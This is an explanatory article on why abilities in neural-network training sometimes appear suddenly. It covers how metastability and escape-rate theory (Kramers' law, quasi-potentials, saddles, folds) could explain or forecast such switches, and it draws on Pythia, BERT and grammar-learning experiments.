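# Predicting sudden changes of behaviour during training with metastability theory

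## Sudden changes during training and why they are hard to foresee

A neural network acquires its abilities through training, a long sequence of small adjustments to its internal numbers. The effects of these adjustments usually build up gradually, but sometimes what a network can do, or how it does it, changes within a short stretch of training after a long period in which little seemed to happen. Metastability theory, a branch of probability and statistical physics, deals with noisy systems that stay in one state for a long time until a rare fluctuation carries them into another. For example, very pure water can remain liquid well below its freezing point until a small cluster of ice happens to form, and then it freezes quickly. Until then the water is metastable, meaning that only a large enough disturbance will make it freeze. Some researchers think that networks in training stay in one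 state in much the same way, and if they do, the theory might help to forecast the switch.

### How training works and how engineers watch it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how wrong the network is. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the data. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9 nats.

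Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss step by step. At each step the training program draws a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a little the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Because a batch is only a sample, $g_t$ equals the gradient over all the data plus a random error. The average part of the motion is called the drift, and the random part is called minibatch noise. Smaller batches make the noise stronger, and a larger learning rate increases the effect of each error on the parameters. The training loss can be pictured as a height over the space of all possible parameter values, called the loss landscape,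 where drift moves the network downhill and noise moves it in random directions. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step and so favours solutions with small parameters. Developers of language models mostly use Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each parameter separately.

A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It fixes the initial parameters and often the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed are the closest thing to repeating an experiment. Engineers follow a run mainly through its loss curve, which takes almost no computation to record. At intervals they also save a checkpoint, a full copy of the parameters, and test it with questions. They can see what happened between two checkpoints only as a difference between them.

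### An ability that arrives between two checkpoints

Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, to study when individual abilities appear. In one task, copying, the prompt shows a string of items and then repeats it without the last item, which the model has to supply. For most of the run they plotted, the probability the model gave to the right token stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the whole change took less than one per cent of training.

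The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed. Larger models jumped earlier on average. Models of the two largest sizes learned the task with all ten seeds, but some smaller models never learned it. An engineer who had watched one run could therefore have predicted only roughly when a second run with the same design would gain the same ability.

The loss curve is of little help here because it is an average over everything the network predicts. Suppose an ability matters for one token in ten thousand and saves 5 nats each time. Its arrival lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats, which the ordinary jitter of the curve easily swallows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general idea in one line, in which $p_i$ is the frequency with which the data call for skill $i$:

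$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_{i\ \text{not yet learned}} p_i$$

Every skill is either present or absent, so each term vanishes all at once, but the sum can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out the case in which frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and the network learns common skills before rare ones. Once it has learned the first $n$ skills, the remaining terms have a sum proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, which falls gradually as $n$ grows. They then built a matching data set of 500 small puzzles, some far more frequent than others. In each puzzle, the network has to determine whether a particular three bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or an even number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly.

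On real text, when Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. The loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, as if each token drew on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate such overlapping skills. Their method splits the change in loss on each example into contributions from movement along selected directions in parameter space, then groups examples whose contributions change together. In a model that was learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the plain loss curves recovered only the positions of the digits, while their method also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. A flat stretch of the loss curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing in the model. However, the method needs the saved checkpoints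 of a run, so it finds these changes in hindsight.

### The same score by different means

A network can also change how it does a task while its score stays the same. Two networks, or one network at two times, show *mechanistically distinct behaviours* if they reach a similar loss by different internal computations. The difference matters for inputs on which those computations produce different outputs.

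*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies such a case using English questions. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb to the front. A network can learn to move the main auxiliary, which is the correct rule, or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give the same result for most short sentences, and the training data contained only sentences on which they agree. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the second rule wrongly moves "doesn't" to the front. Across 50 seeds, every network scored 100 per cent on the usual test. On sentences where the rules differ, the runs that settled ended at either 100 per cent or zero. Other runs switched back and forth between the rules during training, while their training loss and their score on the usual test stayed steady.

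Larger models show the same thing less clearly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used syntax, while the worse ones treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words.

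New test sentences can reveal a difference in behaviour, but not which components produce it. To find those components, researchers intervene on the network. In an ablation, they switch off one component and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the network at that checkpoint needs the component. In patching, they run the network, overwrite some of its internal values with values saved from another run, and observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the behaviour then appears, the overwritten values carry the information that was missing. Two networks with equal scores are mechanistically distinct if ablating a component removes the behaviour from one, while ablating its counterpart does not affect the other, provided that no backup component takes over.

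Baherwani and colleagues applied patching across time. Attention heads are the model components that determine which earlier tokens feed into each prediction. They recorded each head's attention pattern just after the jump and imposed it on the checkpoint just before, one head at a time. They then imposed the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together, which restored most of the missing ability in the earlier checkpoint. They had selected those heads by the same effect they then measured, so the number 16 means little. But the rest of the earlier network was evidently already in place, and the main thing missing was the right attention patterns.

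Claims of this kind can be wrong, as the best-known example shows. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face with 59 hours. They concluded that some networks add angles, while others average two points on the circle and work out which slice of the disc contains the average. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same kinds of network, including trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at whole groups of neurons together, found the same disc in both kinds, and concluded that both use one algorithm. Whether two computations count as different can therefore depend on how closely researchers look. The grammar case is clearer because its two rules give opposite answers.

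### Jumps that come from the ruler

Some sudden changes are products of the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their target was the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger, but the argument carries over to training time. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the examiner gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If the errors are independent, the score is

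$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

When answers are five tokens long, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When they are twenty tokens long, the same increases lift it from almost zero to 0.08 to 12 per cent. A plot of the longer task therefore looks flat and then rises suddenly, even though the model improved steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, performance improved smoothly rather than jumping. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, two scores that give no partial credit.

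The replies do not dispute the arithmetic, but they point to jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of exam questions and scored them in three ways, two of them continuous. Under all three, performance began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. This establishes a threshold in loss but not necessarily a jump in time, since a network may cross the threshold slowly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of the answer, and runs with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used for a jump, because four models that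 score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall well short of it. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others.

The copying experiment needs the same scrutiny. It involves a single token, so $L = 1$ and the power law above does not distort the result, but measuring probability can still make a gradual change look sudden. A steady fall in loss from 9 nats to 5 raises the probability of the right token only from about 0.0001 to 0.007, which looks like a flat line at zero on an ordinary plot. Loss in nats is the safer measure, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports it for a similar ability in Pythia. The score is how much lower the model's loss is on a random sequence when it has already seen that sequence once. It rose from 0.022 nats after 1.07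 billion tokens of training to 9.7 nats one stage later, after about 2.1 billion. That is very fast relative to the full run of roughly 300 billion tokens, but slower relative to the training done up to that point, because the amount of text the model had seen doubled over the interval.

A workable rule is therefore to count an abrupt change as a switch only if a continuous measure of behaviour, or a measure of the network's internals, also changes quickly compared with the wait before it. Either measure is enough, because one can change quickly while the other changes gradually. In grokking, for example, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, the internal mechanisms develop gradually before the loss on new examples drops.

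### What an early test can promise

Developers do some of their testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies during training, when it is easier to stop or change course. These tests are useful for judging the final model only if it resembles the one tested. Barez and colleagues argue that if a small amount of further training can suddenly bring a new capability, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. The grammar experiment shows that a network can also follow the wrong rule and still get full marks, so even a test of the final checkpoint gives assurance only if networks using different mechanisms would answer its questions differently.

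More frequent tests would shorten the time a switch can go unnoticed, but they would take more resources and still detect it only after it had happened. A forecast would be more useful because it would come before the switch. Howe says a forecast should state in advance when the ability will appear, with a margin of error, and should give no warning in runs where the ability never appears. Few proposed warning signs have been tested this way. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for them is retrospective, meaning that researchers first studied the finished mechanism and then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

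The kind of forecast that is possible depends on why the network's behaviour stays the same before it suddenly changes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare loss to energy and the noise of SGD to temperature. In this analogy, a network can stay near a local minimum of the loss until noise happens to push it over the surrounding barrier. They also warn that the noise varies with direction and position in the loss landscape, so the standard formulas for a system at a uniform temperature may not hold. In a rival account, the network drifts slowly across a nearly flat region and eventually leaves it without needing a rare fluctuation. An observer might be able to measure this slow movement and extrapolate from it. If the change depends on a rare fluctuation instead, it might only be possible to predict the escape rate, which is the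 probability of leaving per unit of time.

The first question is whether metastability explains sudden switches in training, that is, whether noise actually carries the network over a barrier. The second is whether, where it does, the theory can forecast a switch in a run that has not yet had one.

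## What escape theory predicts and how to test for it

Metastability theory starts from something much simpler than a neural network: a particle that slides along a line with two valleys while random kicks jostle it. Its position $x$ changes according to

$$dx = -U'(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

Here $U(x)$ is the height of the ground, so the first term moves the particle downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The second term is the noise. Each $dW$ is a random kick with mean zero and variance $dt$, independent of all earlier kicks, and the temperature $T$ scales the kicks. For a network, $x$ stands for the parameters, $U$ for the loss and $T$ for the strength of the minibatch noise.

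### Kramers' law

Let the particle start at $a$, the bottom of one valley, and let $b$ be the top of the hill between the two. The barrier is $\Delta U = U(b) - U(a)$. Without noise the particle would stay at $a$ for ever. With weak noise it jitters around $a$ until an unusual run of kicks in one direction takes it over the top. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers gave a formula for the mean waiting time $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, whose later proofs and limits Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews:

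$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(a)\,|U''(b)|}}\; e^{\Delta U/T}$$

The exponential matters most. A particle that has settled in the valley is about $e^{-\Delta U/T}$ times as likely to be near the top as near the bottom, so the wait grows roughly in proportion to $e^{\Delta U/T}$. The curvature $U''(a)$ measures how steep the valley's sides are. In a steep valley the particle returns to the bottom quickly after each failed climb, so it makes more attempts per unit of time. The curvature $|U''(b)|$ measures how sharp the hilltop is. On a flat top the particle wanders back and forth and often slides back into the valley, which lengthens the wait.

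Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, derives the formula from an equation for $w(x)$, the mean remaining wait of a particle at $x$. Over a short time $dt$ the remaining wait must fall by $dt$ on average. Averaging over the next kick turns this condition into $T w'' - U' w' = -1$, which has an exact solution:

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{T}\int_a^{c} e^{U(y)/T}\,dy \int_{-\infty}^{y} e^{-U(z)/T}\,dz$$

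Timing stops when the particle reaches $c$, in the far valley. When $T$ is small, nearly all of the inner integral comes from near the valley bottom $a$, and nearly all of the outer one from near the hilltop $b$. $U$ is roughly a parabola at both places, so each integral is roughly a Gaussian. The inner one comes to $\sqrt{2\pi T/U''(a)}\,e^{-U(a)/T}$ and the outer one to $\sqrt{2\pi T/|U''(b)|}\,e^{U(b)/T}$. When their product is divided by $T$, the temperature cancels everywhere except in the exponent. Stopping at the hilltop instead would halve the answer, because a particle that has just reached the top slides back half the time.

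Berglund's review includes the landscape $U = x^4/4 - x^2/2$, which has valleys at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and a hilltop at $0$. The barrier is 0.25 and the curvatures are 2 and $-1$, so the factor in front of the exponential is $2\pi/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.4$. At $T = 0.05$ the exponential is $e^5 \approx 148$ and the mean wait is about 660 units of time. Halving the temperature raises the exponential to $e^{10}$ and the wait to about 98,000. Even lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 more than triples the wait, to about 2,300. Evaluating the exact integral numerically gives about 730 at $T = 0.05$, so the formula is about ten per cent too low there, and the error shrinks as the noise weakens. The final slide into the other valley takes only a few units of time, so an observer sees a long plateau and then a jump.

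The law holds only when the barrier is much higher than the temperature. Otherwise, as Chakraborty notes, the particle crosses before it settles in the valley, so its waiting time depends on where it started and there is no single escape rate.

With many parameters, the hilltop becomes a mountain pass. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because the ground falls away in one direction and rises in all the others. The law becomes

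$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{|\lambda_1(b)|}\sqrt{\frac{|\det H(b)|}{\det H(a)}}\; e^{\Delta U/T}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ and $\lambda_1(b)$ is its one negative eigenvalue at the pass. A broad pass shortens the wait, and a broad starting valley lengthens it. The first full proof came only in 2004. The prefactor does not contain $T$, so a plot of the logarithm of the wait against $1/T$ should be a straight line with slope $\Delta U$.

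Berglund points out that the prefactor becomes zero or infinite, and so meaningless, if any of the curvatures is zero. This is a problem for neural networks because, as Huang and Deng describe, the curvature of their loss is close to zero in a great many directions. The exponential still holds, so an engineer can hope to predict how the wait changes with noise long before predicting its absolute length.

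### The least costly way out

Kramers' law also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the drift is the downhill slope of some landscape. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell dropped the second assumption, and their theory extends to uneven noise as well. They asked how likely the system is to follow a given path $\varphi(t)$. Let $f$ be the drift. In a short time $dt$ the drift moves the system by $f\,dt$, so the noise has to supply the rest, $(\dot\varphi - f)\,dt$. The probability of a Gaussian kick of that size is proportional to $\exp(-|\dot\varphi - f|^2\,dt/4T)$. Multiplying over all the short steps of the path gives

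$$P(\text{path}) \approx e^{-S(\varphi)/T}, \qquad S(\varphi) = \frac{1}{4}\int |\dot\varphi - f(\varphi)|^2\,dt$$

The quantity $S$ is the action of the path. It is zero for a path that follows the drift and grows with every stretch that goes against it. The quasi-potential $V$ is the smallest action of any path, of any duration, from the resting state to the edge of its valley. As the noise weakens, the path with the smallest action becomes far more likely than the others. If one way out has an action of 0.25 and another 0.30, the first is about 7 times as likely at $T = 0.025$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $T = 0.005$. Escapes should therefore follow nearly the same route, though at unpredictable times.

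To estimate the wait from the escape path, we can divide time into windows long enough for one attempt. In each window the system leaves with probability about $p = e^{-V/T}$, so it needs $1/p$ windows on average, and the wait grows as $e^{V/T}$. Almada (2014), in *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem*, gives the precise theorem that, for any small margin $\delta$, the probability that the wait lies between $e^{(V-\delta)/T}$ and $e^{(V+\delta)/T}$ approaches 1 as the noise goes to zero. This determines only the exponent. If $V/T$ is 10, a ten per cent error in $V$ changes the predicted wait by a factor of 2.7.

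When the noise is even in all directions and the drift is $-\nabla U$, the quasi-potential is simply the barrier height. Expanding the square shows why:

$$S = \frac{1}{4}\int |\dot\varphi + \nabla U|^2\,dt = \frac{1}{4}\int |\dot\varphi - \nabla U|^2\,dt + \int \dot\varphi\cdot\nabla U\,dt$$

The last integral is the height gained along the path, whatever its route. The integral before it cannot be negative, and it is zero if $\dot\varphi = +\nabla U$, that is, if the path retraces a noise-free particle's descent in reverse. The smallest action for a climb to the pass is therefore $\Delta U$, and the descent on the far side adds nothing to the action. (Berglund puts ½ in front of the action instead of ¼ and so gets twice the barrier height, with a matching 2 in the exponent.) Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*,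 apply the same calculation to SGD with even noise, using the training loss in place of $U$.

When noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the heights of the passes alone can give the wrong prediction of where the system will leave a valley. Suppose a valley has two passes. One is 0.25 high, in a direction where the temperature is 0.05. The other is 0.5 high, in a direction where the temperature is 0.2, and the two directions do not interact. The exponential factor in the expected escape time is $e^{5} \approx 148$ for the low pass and $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ for the high one, so the system usually leaves over the higher pass.

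### A rate, not a date

A particle in a valley forgets a kick within the relaxation time, about $1/U''(a)$, which is half a unit of time in the example. Each new attempt therefore starts afresh, and a thousand failures make the next success no likelier. Berglund cites a theorem by Martin Day that makes this exact in the limit of weak noise:

$$P(\tau > t) = e^{-t/\mathbb{E}[\tau]}$$

This is the exponential distribution, the only memoryless continuous distribution. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so its coefficient of variation (CV), the ratio of the two, is 1.

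This makes the time of the switch hard to predict. With a mean wait of 660, one particle in ten leaves before time 70 and one in ten is still waiting at time 1,520. The interval between those times contains the switch in eight runs out of ten, and it spans a factor of 22. A run that has already waited 1,520 units still has an expected remaining wait of 660. Better knowledge of the landscape cannot narrow the interval, because the landscape determines only the rate of switching, while the time of a particular switch depends on future kicks. In a training run, the seed fixes the order of the batches and so, in principle, the time of the switch, but working out that time from the seed generally requires doing the run.

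A switching rate is still useful, and the simplest estimate divides the number of switches in a set of runs by the total time the runs spent waiting, including those that never switched. Ten observed switches give the rate to within about 30 per cent. If the landscape or the noise changes during training, the rate becomes a function of time, $k(t)$, and the chance that a run has not yet switched is $\exp(-\int k\,dt)$. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run, as most developers do, weakens the noise and can reduce $k$ so sharply that a run which has not switched by then probably never will. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method that deliberately cools a noisy search, has the same difficulty. Almada gives the known guarantee that such a search ends up near the lowest valley, which requires the temperature to fall no faster than a constant divided by the logarithm of time.

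The memoryless law applies to one valley with one kind of exit. Berglund discusses a landscape with three valleys, where a particle starting in the shallow one nearly always goes straight to the deepest. Rarely, it falls into the other deep valley first and stays there so long that these few cases dominate the mean waiting time. Waiting times that mix a fast rate with a slow one have a CV above 1, and their mean is a poor estimate of how long a typical run takes.

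### Other ways to get a plateau and a jump

A long wait followed by a quick change does not show that noise carried the system over a barrier, because at least three other mechanisms produce the same pattern.

A system can linger near a saddle without being trapped there, because the forces close to the saddle are weak. A small displacement $x$ in the downhill direction grows exponentially, following $\dot x = \lambda x$, so a noise-free run that starts at distance $x_0$ from the balance point takes about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1/x_0)$ to leave. If the run starts on the balance point, noise has to provide the first displacement. *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai, 2018) gives the typical time in this case as $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2T}$ is the size of the noise. Because this time depends only logarithmically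 on the noise, halving $T$ adds about 0.35 units to the wait for a particle placed on the hilltop of the double well. The wait in the valley grows exponentially with $1/T$, and going from $T = 0.05$ to $0.025$ adds 97,000 units.

Saddles and barriers also differ in the spread of escape times. Almada's limit theorem implies that the standard deviation of the time at a saddle settles at about $1.1/\lambda$ as the noise weakens, while the mean keeps growing. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the CV is roughly 0.15. But Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai prove that once a run has stayed at a saddle longer than the typical time by a fixed factor above 1, its remaining time there is exponentially distributed. An exponential tail alone is therefore not evidence of a barrier. The exponential has to fit the whole distribution.

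*Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a review about brains, also counts noise-free movement along a chain of saddles as metastable dynamics, although this needs no rare fluctuation. The difference between this movement and escape by a rare fluctuation matters for neural networks because saddles are common in their training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, and which move from saddle to saddle as they learn one feature after another. It concludes that SGD noise does not fundamentally alter this sequence. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) adds weight decay to networks of the same family and finds real barriers. So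 the same architecture can plateau at a saddle or behind a barrier, depending on weight decay, a setting that a developer might regard as a detail.

Another mechanism is steady drift. Some quantity in the network changes at a nearly constant speed $v$, and the behaviour flips when it has covered a distance $L$ to a threshold. For example, a classifier outputs the answer with the highest score, so its output changes all at once when a slowly rising score overtakes another. Weight decay is a natural source of such drift. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that the gradient leaves alone halves about every 6,900 steps. Chakraborty's equation for the mean wait covers this case too, and for constant speed its solution is $L/v$, with no temperature in it. Noise affects only the spread:

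$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{2T}{vL}}$$

This ratio is how far noise alone would typically move the quantity during the wait, divided by the distance to the threshold. When the ratio is small, extrapolation can predict when the quantity will reach the threshold.

In the remaining mechanism, the valley disappears. As conditions change, the bottom of the valley and the top of the barrier approach each other and merge in a fold, and the system then has to move. In the double well, adding a tilt $-hx$ lowers the left valley's barrier from 0.25 at $h = 0$ to about 0.16 at $h = 0.1$ and 0.08 at $h = 0.2$, and the barrier vanishes at $h \approx 0.385$. In training, the tilt might come from a schedule for the learning rate or weight decay, or from slow learning elsewhere in the network. Such a system rarely switches exactly at the fold. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*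 (2021) describes how a parameter that moves at a finite speed passes the fold before the system responds, going further past it when it moves faster, and how noise makes the switching point vary. Noise can also push the system out of the valley before the fold. At $T = 0.025$, a tilt of 0.2, about halfway to the fold, cuts the mean wait from 98,000 to roughly 150.

That last number shows how easily the mechanisms mix. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), written with the climate in mind, sorts sudden changes into those caused by a fold or a similar loss of stability, those caused by noise, and those in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow, but notes that real cases may combine them. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) demonstrates such a combination in a laboratory combustor, where turbulence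 supplied the noise while the experimenters ramped a control parameter through the point of instability. This matters for prediction because a flattening valley may give warning signs before it disappears, whereas a switch caused by noise alone involves no approach to a fold. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers still debate whether early-warning signals are useful for switches caused by noise.

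### Tests that separate the four

The mechanisms respond differently to interventions, and a researcher with saved checkpoints can carry out most of these interventions on a small network.

| Test | Escape from a valley | Slow passage by a saddle | Steady drift to a threshold | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the noise $T$ | Wait multiplies by about $e^{\Delta U/T}$ | Wait grows by at most a small fixed amount | Mean wait hardly changes, spread narrows | Switch comes somewhat later |
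| CV across seeds | About 1 | Well below 1 when noise is weak | Near 0 when noise is weak | Near 0 unless noise ends the state early |
| Hysteresis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Remove the noise | No switch | Switch, unless the run sits exactly at the balance point | Switch at about the same time | Switch shortly after the fold |
| Branch several runs from one checkpoint, with different data order | Waits scatter widely, with the same mean from early and late checkpoints | Waits scatter from an early checkpoint and agree from a late one | Waits agree and shorten as the checkpoint gets later | Waits agree and shorten as the checkpoint gets later |

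The response to noise is the most informative row, because only one column contains an exponential. Ersoy and Wiesner test for the exponential by plotting the logarithm of the wait against batch size divided by learning rate, which stands in for $1/T$, and looking for a straight line. The points need to cover a wide range of waits, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range. Batch size is the cleaner setting to vary, because the learning rate also changes how far the drift moves the parameters per step. An experimenter who varies the learning rate therefore has to measure time as steps multiplied by learning rate.

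The CV is easy to compute but is weak evidence on its own. With ten seeds, the number that the Pythia experiment used for each model size, the estimate for a memoryless process is uncertain by about 0.3. Ten seeds are therefore enough to distinguish a CV of 1 from 0.15, but not from 0.7. Seeds can also differ in initialisation as well as noise, and if each initialisation gives a different drift speed, steady drift can produce a CV of 1 without any barrier.

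Branching removes this confusion, because all the copies start from identical parameters. It works best from two checkpoints, one early on the plateau and one late. If the mean remaining wait is the same from both, the run was not making hidden progress towards the change. If the wait is shorter from the later checkpoint, the run was making progress that the loss curve did not show. Branching can also locate the barrier, because branches from a checkpoint deep in the valley nearly all fall back at first, while those from a checkpoint at the pass split about evenly between the two sides.

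Escape by noise requires two stable states under the same settings, and *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of noise-induced tipping. A test for hysteresis shows whether both states exist. A researcher prepares one network in each state and then trains both under identical conditions. One way to prepare them is to train one network under different settings first, as Ersoy and Wiesner did with their trapped networks. If each network stays in its starting state for a long time, a barrier separates the two states. A system approaching a fold also passes this test if the researcher runs it before the valley vanishes.

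The test that looks most direct, removing the noise by computing each step from all the data, can mislead. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*. They trained a network of two neurons with weight decay until both responded to almost the same inputs, then switched to a task that requires the neurons to differ. Only inputs that activate one neuron and not the other can push the two apart, and those inputs had become extremely rare. The gradient over all possible inputs includes their effect at every step, but a small batch almost never contains one, and meanwhile weight decay draws the neurons closer together.

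From the same checkpoint, noise-free gradient descent separated the neurons at about the predicted time, while four SGD runs with different data stayed stuck. Zhao and colleagues prove that, after long enough training on the first task, such a network very probably stays stuck for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks. An experimenter who had only switched off the noise would have concluded that the network was at a saddle and expected the SGD runs to leave soon. Varying the noise would have revealed the error, because larger batches made escape more likely in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the opposite of what Kramers' law predicts.

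## Whether training noise can drive an escape

Kramers' law assumes random kicks that are equally strong in every direction and at every point. The kicks in SGD come from the choice of batch, and their strength varies with both direction and position. They may still carry a network over a barrier, but the theory then needs a more accurate description of the noise than a single temperature.

### SGD as a diffusion

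Let $C(\theta)$ be the covariance of the gradient across single training examples, a matrix that records how strongly the gradient varies in each direction. A batch averages $B$ such gradients, so the random error in its gradient has covariance $C/B$, and each step multiplies both the gradient and its error by $\eta$. Now measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and consider $n$ steps, a time $t = n\eta$, during which the parameters hardly move. The drift adds up to $-n\eta\nabla L = -t\,\nabla L$. Independent errors add their variances, which gives $n\eta^2 C/B = t\,\eta C/B$. With many steps the sum of the errors is close to Gaussian, and the result is a diffusion:

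$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;C(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW$$

The noise term for the particle in Kramers' law was $\sqrt{2T}\,dW$. If training noise had the same variance $c$ in every direction, the equation for training would match the particle's at $T = \eta c/(2B)$. The effective temperature is usually written as $\eta/B$, which omits $c$ and includes only the two settings an engineer controls. Halving the batch size should therefore have the same effect as doubling the learning rate, provided that time is measured as steps multiplied by learning rate.

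The derivation assumes small steps. Along a direction of curvature $h$, noise-free gradient descent multiplies the distance to the valley bottom by $1 - \eta h$ at each step, which approximates continuous descent only if $\eta h$ is much less than 1. With larger steps, as Huang and Deng describe, even noise-free descent behaves as if the landscape were approximately $L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$. Raising the learning rate and the batch size together leaves $\eta/B$ unchanged but alters this landscape, so the ratio alone is no longer a sufficient description. Momentum, which carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous step, multiplies the effective temperature by $1/(1-m)$, which is 10 at the usual setting of $m = 0.9$.

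Adam departs further from the diffusion. It divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes, so the drift no longer points straight downhill, and the optimiser's memory becomes part of the system's state. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues only that Adam still leaves drift plus noise that depends on position. Dong also names the changing landscape as an unsolved problem. A theory of one circuit treats the rest of the network as fixed, but in a real run the rest keeps learning. Escape theory applies only if the landscape changes slowly compared with the time the circuit needs to settle in its valley.

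The diffusion can also give the wrong escape rate even when it tracks SGD accurately over a fixed stretch of time. The proofs that it tracks SGD cover any such stretch, with an error that vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. But Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* that the diffusion takes exponentially long to settle into its long-run distribution as the learning rate shrinks. For example, suppose that at some point on a one-dimensional slope, every training example has a gradient that pushes downhill. No batch can then push uphill there, so SGD with small steps never gets past that point, but the diffusion eventually does because its Gaussian kicks have unlimited size.

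Huang and Deng review reports that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are far more common than under a Gaussian. Under one such model, the escape time depends mainly on the width of the valley and hardly on its depth, so Kramers' law would not hold. The evidence is disputed. In language models, the heavy tails may simply reflect word frequencies, since a few words are very common and many are rare.

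### Noise that fades as the loss falls

Even where the diffusion is a good approximation, its noise is far from thermal. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked out its form for squared-error loss. If the network outputs $f$ where the label is $y$, the gradient for that example is $(f-y)\nabla f$, the error times the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. As the errors shrink, every gradient shrinks with them. If the size of the error is unrelated to the sensitivity across examples, then near the bottom of a valley

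$$\frac{C(\theta)}{B} \approx \frac{2L(\theta)}{B}\,H$$

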